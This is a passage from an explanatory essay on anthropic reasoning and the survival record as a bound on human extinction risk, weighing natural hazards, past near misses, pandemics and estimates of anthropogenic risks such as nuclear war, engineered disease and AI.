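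Jessica Taylor argues that both rules reject the anthropic shadow, even in a universe with a single inhabited world. In Taylor's example, a cold war has either a 99% or a 10% chance of ending in extinction, and the two possibilities are equally plausible at the outset. A billion people live before the war and, if humanity survives, another billion live after it. People living after the war should favour the safer possibility by 90 to 1, because humanity survives 90% of the time under that possibility and 1% of the time under the other. The rules start from different probabilities, since self-indication gives extra weight to the safer possibility because it has more people on average. They reach the same odds because every outcome with survivors has the same total population.

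The view that existence is never evidence of anything, because nobody observes their own absence, is a poor guide to risk. Toby Crisford tests it with a thought experiment about two guns, one that fires 1 time in 1,000 and one that fires 999 times in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger at their own head and survives. If survival were uninformative, the player would have no reason to prefer either gun for a second round. But players who plan to keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while those who plan to switch survive both about 1 time in 1,000.

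### The best case for the shadow

The defender's best reply is that the gun example has only one player, while the universe may have very many. If enough people play, somebody will survive even with the more dangerous gun, so it is no surprise that somebody exists.

Whether this helps depends partly on whether all the planets share the same risk. In the previous section's example, where half the planets are safe and half are dangerous, there will be about 400 million scientific species on safe planets for every one on a dangerous planet. Anyone who uses the uncorrected formula will therefore almost certainly be right, though the few scientists on dangerous planets will be badly wrong. Hazards do seem to vary from planet to planet. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković 2007), which introduced the 5.5-fold example, reports that the nearby star Tau Ceti may have about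 ten times as much comet and asteroid material around it as the Sun.

The case for an anthropic shadow is stronger if the extinction rate is the same everywhere and only its value is unknown. Brewer and colleagues calculate that the probability of at least one observer existing is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of sites and p is the chance that observers arise at any one of them. The existence of an observer is therefore evidence only against values of p so low that there would probably be no observers anywhere. If a human-like species needs exactly 200,000 years to reach science and the extinction rate is 1 in 10,000 per year, p is about 1 in 485 million for each species. The chance that any of them reaches science is about 1 in 485 if a million such species have arisen, but at least one almost certainly does if a trillion have. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) reaches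 a similar result for life on planets. Under one of its rules of inference, when there are very many sites, finding life at one's own gives no information about how common life is.

But people know how old their species is, not just that somebody exists, and what they should infer from its age depends on the reference class. Crisford found that the anthropic shadow can be defended only if there are very many inhabited worlds and the class is restricted to observers at the same point in their planet's history. The figures below show how much the choice of class matters. They assume very many planets with equal, constant populations and a fixed 200,000-year wait that has just ended, and compare extinction rates of 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000.

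| Rule and reference class | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|
| Self-indication | 1 in a million, by 400 million to 1 |
| Self-sampling from all humans and human-like beings | 1 in a million, by 4 million to 1 |
| Self-sampling from all members of species that have reached observerhood | 1 in 10,000, by 100 to 1 |
| Self-sampling only from those whose species is 200,000 years old | Neither |

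The third row is a version of the doomsday argument, which holds that people are unlikely to live unusually early in their species' history, so the future is probably short. In this version, people living in the first century of science make up 1% of the class if scientific species last 10,000 years on average, and 0.01% if they last a million. A defender of the anthropic shadow as originally described has to exclude from the class both early humans, who would make the record informative, and future scientists, who would bring in the doomsday argument.

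There is some reason to leave early humans out of the reference class, since they couldn't have asked how old their species was. The reason for leaving out future scientists seems less clear. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class makes no real difference as long as the class is large enough for the question, and that a smaller class gives wrong answers. A question about how often species die young seems to need a class that includes members of species that died young. Not everyone will accept this, and the underlying disagreement is still open. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) describes the same dispute about life in general, in which one side treats life's existence as evidence and the other treats it as a starting point.

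Even a defender may think the effect is limited. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) estimates that it shortens Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases, which would still leave at least millions of years. Turchin worries more that a sterilising catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a small human action could set it off.

### What the dispute changes

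If science can arise early by chance, it matters little whether the survival record needs correcting. With a single chance step, the correction loosens the strict bound by only a fifth. Even under the more cautious assumption at the end of the previous section, it loosens the bound less than threefold.

If observerhood requires a fixed wait of 200,000 years, correcting the survival record makes a large difference, because Thomas's argument keeps the whole bound and the adjusted likelihood gives none. A critic who wants to discard the record must therefore defend both the fixed wait and a way of reasoning that treats humanity's arrival at observerhood as no evidence about the dangers it survived. Thomas's argument makes that reasoning hard to accept if there is only one planet, and if there are very many, the reasoning can be defended only with an oddly narrow reference class.

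## Checks against other evidence, and which risks the bound covers

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compared their bound with four kinds of evidence that are less open to the selection objection: the extinction rates of mammals, the lifespans of other hominin species (hominins are humans and their extinct close relatives), the frequency of known hazards, and the frequency of mass extinctions. For example, a mammal species that died out ten million years ago left bones for palaeontologists to find, and its extinction had little effect on whether palaeontologists would ever exist. People therefore observe most animal extinctions from outside, as Jill the Martian observes Earth.

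If the bound is correct, neither the extinction rate of species similar to ours nor the rate of catastrophes that could kill everyone should exceed it.

### Other mammals and other humans

Biologists measure extinction rates per million species-years, so a rate of 1 means that about one species in a million dies out each year. In these units, the strict bound of 1 in 14,500 a year is 69. The estimates for mammals in the 2019 paper range from 0.023 to 1.8, so the strict bound is 38 times the highest estimate. A species with that highest rate would have a 70% chance of lasting 200,000 years, which makes humanity's survival fairly ordinary for a mammal.

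The estimates differ so much mainly because biologists used different methods. The high one comes from fossils, and the low one comes from family trees reconstructed from the DNA of living species. Some biologists doubt that such trees can reveal how often species died out. De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction*, combined trees, fossils and simulations for plants and animals generally, and concluded that the typical rate may be closer to 0.1. This disagreement doesn't affect the bound. Humans may also be safer than a typical mammal because they are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, although large bodies and slow reproduction sometimes go with a higher risk.

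Hominins seem to have died out faster than most mammals. Fossils of the median hominin species span 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If the risk is constant, those medians imply extinction rates of about 1 in 890,000 and 1 in 1.4 million per year, both far below the strict bound. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Our ancestors or relatives probably drove some of the other species to extinction, so the purely natural rate may be lower.

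The paper's tightest bound, 1 in 870,000 per year, fits the other evidence less well. It comes from applying the one-in-ten threshold to the two-million-year record of the genus *Homo*, and the highest mammal estimate, 1 in 556,000, exceeds it. The hominin rate would exceed it too if 620,000 years were the average lifespan and not the median. These higher rates are compatible with the record because a genus can replace the species it loses. If each species has a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 556,000, and species split in two as often as they die out, a single species has a 2.7% chance of lasting two million years, but a genus that starts with one species has a 22% chance. Under the same assumption about splitting, the two-million-year record gives a one-in-ten bound of only 1 in 222,000 for a single species. *Homo* has lost this protection because it has only one species left, so 1 in 870,000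 is too optimistic as a bound on the risk to people today.

### Hazards and mass extinctions

The frequencies of known catastrophes are also mostly far below the strict bound.

| Event | Average interval (years) | Times rarer than the strict bound |
|---|---|---|
| Supereruption (1,000 km³ of material), newer estimate | 17,000 | 1.2 |
| Supereruption, older estimate | 1.1 million | 76 |
| Asteroid at least 1 km wide | 500,000 | 35 |
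| Asteroid at least 5 km wide | 6 million | 410 |
| Flood basalt (a vast, long-lasting outpouring of lava) | 32 million | 2,200 |
| Nearby supernova | 100 million | 6,900 |
| Nearby gamma-ray burst | 170 million | 12,000 |
| Vacuum collapse | over 1 billion | over 69,000 |
| Mass extinction, wider count (18 in 541 million years) | 30 million | 2,100 |
| Mass extinction, five largest only | 108 million | 7,500 |

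The paper puts the rate of supereruptions at one every 17,000 years, or 5.9 × 10^−5 per year. This is just under its bound of 6.9 × 10^−5, not above it as the paper says, though it is five times higher than the one-in-ten bound of 1 in 87,000. Either way, the comparison would be worrying only if most supereruptions killed everyone. At that rate, about a dozen should have happened in the last 200,000 years, and if all of them were fatal to humanity, our chance of surviving this long would have been about 1 in 130,000. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, lists four that people survived in the last 100,000 years, in Indonesia, New Zealand, Japan and Guatemala.

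The smaller asteroids in the table are probably survivable as well. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate that an impact large enough to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happens about once in 15 million years.

Mass extinctions provide the weakest of the four checks. Species also die out one at a time, through gradual environmental change or competition with other species, so the rarity of mass extinctions is weak evidence about the total risk to any one species. Selection could also make the risk look lower than it was, since humans would never have evolved if a catastrophe had killed all the primates 20 million years ago. But catastrophes that killed a large share of all species and spared our ancestors would still appear in the fossil record, and they are rare.

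### Near misses

If humanity had survived a very dangerous past by luck, we would expect that past to include narrow escapes, because disasters that kill most people are presumably more common than disasters that kill everyone. Researchers have proposed two such escapes.

The Toba eruption was the most severe of the past two million years. In 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose suggested that it had drastically cut the human population, and one climate model later put the global cooling at 8 to 17 °C. More recent evidence points to milder effects. As Baum recounts, a 2021 model found cooling of less than 4 °C in the parts of Africa where people lived, and archaeologists have found signs that hominins survived in India. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. In their 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins consider it unlikely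 that Toba came close to wiping people out.

The other great apes are the most useful evidence, because human observers would exist whether or not gorilla numbers had crashed. Genetic data show no population crash among most great apes around the time of the Toba eruption, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and the orangutans of Sumatra, where Toba is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that if the eruption had been nearly unsurvivable for humans, other species should have suffered more visibly. A short, severe catastrophe with a quick recovery remains possible, since some of the climate records average over decades.

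The other proposed narrow escape is much older. In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (2023), Hu, Hao and colleagues analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people and concluded that their ancestral population had shrunk to about 1,280 breeding individuals between 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. The total population would have been larger, because not everyone has children. Their method, FitCoal, counts how many genetic variants appear in only one of the sampled genomes, how many appear in two, and so on, then searches for the history of population sizes that best reproduces these counts.

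However, quite different histories can produce almost the same tally. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, constructed a history that had only a mild decline but matched the tally from the supposed crash. When they ran three methods on data from this history, two roughly recovered it, but the third, FitCoal, falsely detected a severe crash. They also noted that Hu and colleagues had found the crash only in African populations. Non-Africans separated from their closest African relatives less than 100,000 years ago, so a crash 900,000 years ago should appear in both groups. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, found that a model with the crash fits the data worse than a similar one without it.

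Members of the original team have defended their result. In *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used ten billion simulations to test how accurately FitCoal predicts the tally for a given history. It was much more accurate than mushi, the program Deng and colleagues had used to build their alternative history. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), the team also found no significant difference between African and non-African populations, which would remove one of the oddities. In simulations that included a crash, FitCoal detected it and mushi did not. But this does not answer the critics' main complaint, that FitCoal also detects crashes in populations that never had one. The crash seems doubtful, though the question is still open.

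The dispute does not affect the headline bound, which counts only the last 200,000 years. If the crash happened, it is evidence that human ancestors once came close to extinction, but also that a population that small could last for 117,000 years. By the one-in-ten test, its yearly risk in that period was probably below 1 in 51,000.

### Risks that have changed

The bound applies today only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Some, such as the risk of an asteroid impact, have clearly fallen. Asteroids at least 1 km wide hit Earth about once every 500,000 years, a chance of 1 in 5,000 per century. Astronomers have now tracked about 95% of them, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for an impact in the coming century.

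When a risk has grown, only the years since then count as evidence about its current level, and a short record is weak evidence. By the same one-in-a-million test, 10,000 years of farming and settled life allow an extinction rate as high as about 1 in 720 a year. The 81 years since the first nuclear weapons allow a rate as high as 0.17 a year, or roughly a one in six chance of extinction every year. Nobody thinks the danger is that high, but the test rules out only rates above that.

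Baum argues that most natural risks belong in this category because the hazards have hardly changed, but their effects depend on how people live. A solar storm like the one that disrupted telegraphs in 1859 happens about once every 100 to 500 years. It would not have affected ice-age foragers, but now it could damage power grids and satellites. In 1967 another solar storm interfered with an American early-warning radar in Alaska, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it before an attack. Baum also documented seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an object from space struck Earth and caused a military reaction. Even a small impact could conceivably start a nuclear war if somebody mistook it for an attack, so we can't infer anything about this danger from 200,000 years without nuclear weapons.

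Baum also objects that extinction is not the only outcome that matters. The collapse of civilisation might ruin humanity's long-term prospects even if people survived, and smaller, more frequent disasters could cause it. Early humans had no civilisation to lose, so they could have lived through many disasters that would destroy ours. Baum doesn't calculate the size of these risks. He accepts that the survival record is good evidence against common natural hazards that nobody could survive.

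This is a fair limit on how people should use the bound, but it does less to undermine the bound itself. A solar storm that ended civilisation would violate a bound on extinction only if the collapse also killed the survivors, and humans lived without civilisation for most of their history. Baum replies that a future population might have no subsistence farmers left, and so lack the skills to survive a collapse. That could make extinction more likely than it was for foragers, though billions more people, spread over far more of the world, would all have to fail to survive.

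### Natural pandemics

Disease is the natural risk that has most plausibly grown. Baum draws on a 2018 argument by David Manheim. In the distant past, a very deadly disease might have killed one isolated population and died out with it, leaving no clear archaeological trace. The same disease could now travel around the world by plane. A larger population also has more contact with wild animals, and factory farms give diseases another way to reach people. The survival record is therefore compatible with a high risk of extinction from natural pandemics today.

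Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that if natural disease now had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, most of that risk would be due to human activity. The natural risk was below 1 in 14,000 per year, so modern conditions would need to have raised it at least 14-fold, or 870-fold under their tightest bound.

That is correct, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. Suppose that early humans lived in 50 groups that never met, and that a new disease sometimes killed everyone in the group where it arose. The other groups would survive, so the risk to the species would be almost zero. If the groups then merged into one population, the same disease could kill everyone. The risk to the species could easily rise far more than 14-fold, and Manheim's argument predicts this kind of change.

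The record of past epidemics is a better reason to doubt a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. The 1918 influenza killed 1–5% of the world's population. Epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas may have killed 90% of the indigenous population. That is the closest known case to what Manheim describes, and even there people survived. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible work that describes how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction, since it would have to reach almost everyone and kill or sterilise nearly all of them. They think disease could plausibly contribute to extinction alongside other disasters.

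Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the chance of a natural pandemic causing extinction in the next century is about 1 in 10,000. A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 amounts to 9.5% per century, which is nearly a thousand times higher. Ord agreed that travel has made people less safe in some ways, but said that antibiotics, quarantine and the germ theory of disease have made them safer, and that it was hard to be sure of the net effect. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* reports a 2008 survey of participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk, in which the median estimate was 0.05% by 2100, several times higher than Ord's.

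ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins conclude that the likelihood of extinction from threats unrelated to human activity is "extremely low". They support this with the genus figure of 1 in 870,000, and also quote Baum's warning about modern fragility. That figure is a poor choice for the reason given above, but the frequencies of asteroid impacts, eruptions and stellar explosions support the same conclusion.

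### Is anthropogenic risk larger?

A low natural risk does not by itself show that anthropogenic risk is larger, since both could be tiny. The short record of modern technology does not show this either. Baum gives a standard formula for events that have never happened: after n years without one, the estimated yearly chance is about 1/(3n). This gives about 2 in a million for 200,000 years of natural hazards and about 4 in 1,000 for the 77 years from the first nuclear weapon to 2022. The nuclear figure is some 2,600 times higher only because the record is 2,600 times shorter, and the same method would make any new invention look extremely dangerous.

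Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore offer some direct evidence, which they admit is speculative. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the lower figure implies an extinction risk of 1 in 3,000 that year, more than four times the strict bound.

The calculation uses 1962, which may be the most dangerous year so far. If all the nuclear risk since 1945 had come in that year, the average over the 81 years would be about 1 in 243,000 a year. That is well below the strict bound but still about four times Ord's estimate for all natural risks together, 1 in 10,000 per century. However, the assumption that one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone has little support. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.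 They also describe a disagreement among climate modellers. One group estimates that a war between the United States and Russia would kill over 5 billion people, while another expects less smoke and milder effects.

The 2019 paper also cites a 2009 suggestion that there is roughly a 1% chance of 20 °C of warming, which would make most of the planet uninhabitable. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill have since concluded that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low, though other researchers say the worst cases need more study.

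Ord's case that anthropogenic risk is larger than natural risk depends mostly on newer technologies. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 6, including 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from artificial intelligence. He explained the AI figure to Wiblin and colleagues as a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future. He worries more about engineered diseases than natural ones because somebody might design them to kill everyone, whereas evolution favours diseases that spread, and killing the host often doesn't help them spread.

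Ord's estimates are personal judgements, which he offers only as orders of magnitude. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins say it is reasonable to see some guesswork in them, and note that the philosopher David Thorstad considers the figures for climate change and engineered pandemics too high. In a 2017 paper, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues called the likelihood of full extinction from engineered disease extremely low, though not zero. Respondents to the 2008 Oxford survey gave a similar total to Ord's, 19% by 2100, but their estimates were also subjective. Ord's total is not strictly comparable with the bound on natural extinction risk, because it covers existential catastrophes, which include a permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction.

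Even so, the gap is very wide. Ord's total would have to be 24 times too high to fall to the strict bound of 0.7% per century, and it is easy to imagine guesses like these being that far off. But it would have to be about 1,700 times too high to fall to his estimate for natural risk. That would require the chances of catastrophe from AI, engineered disease and nuclear war to each be below 1 in 10,000 over the next hundred years.
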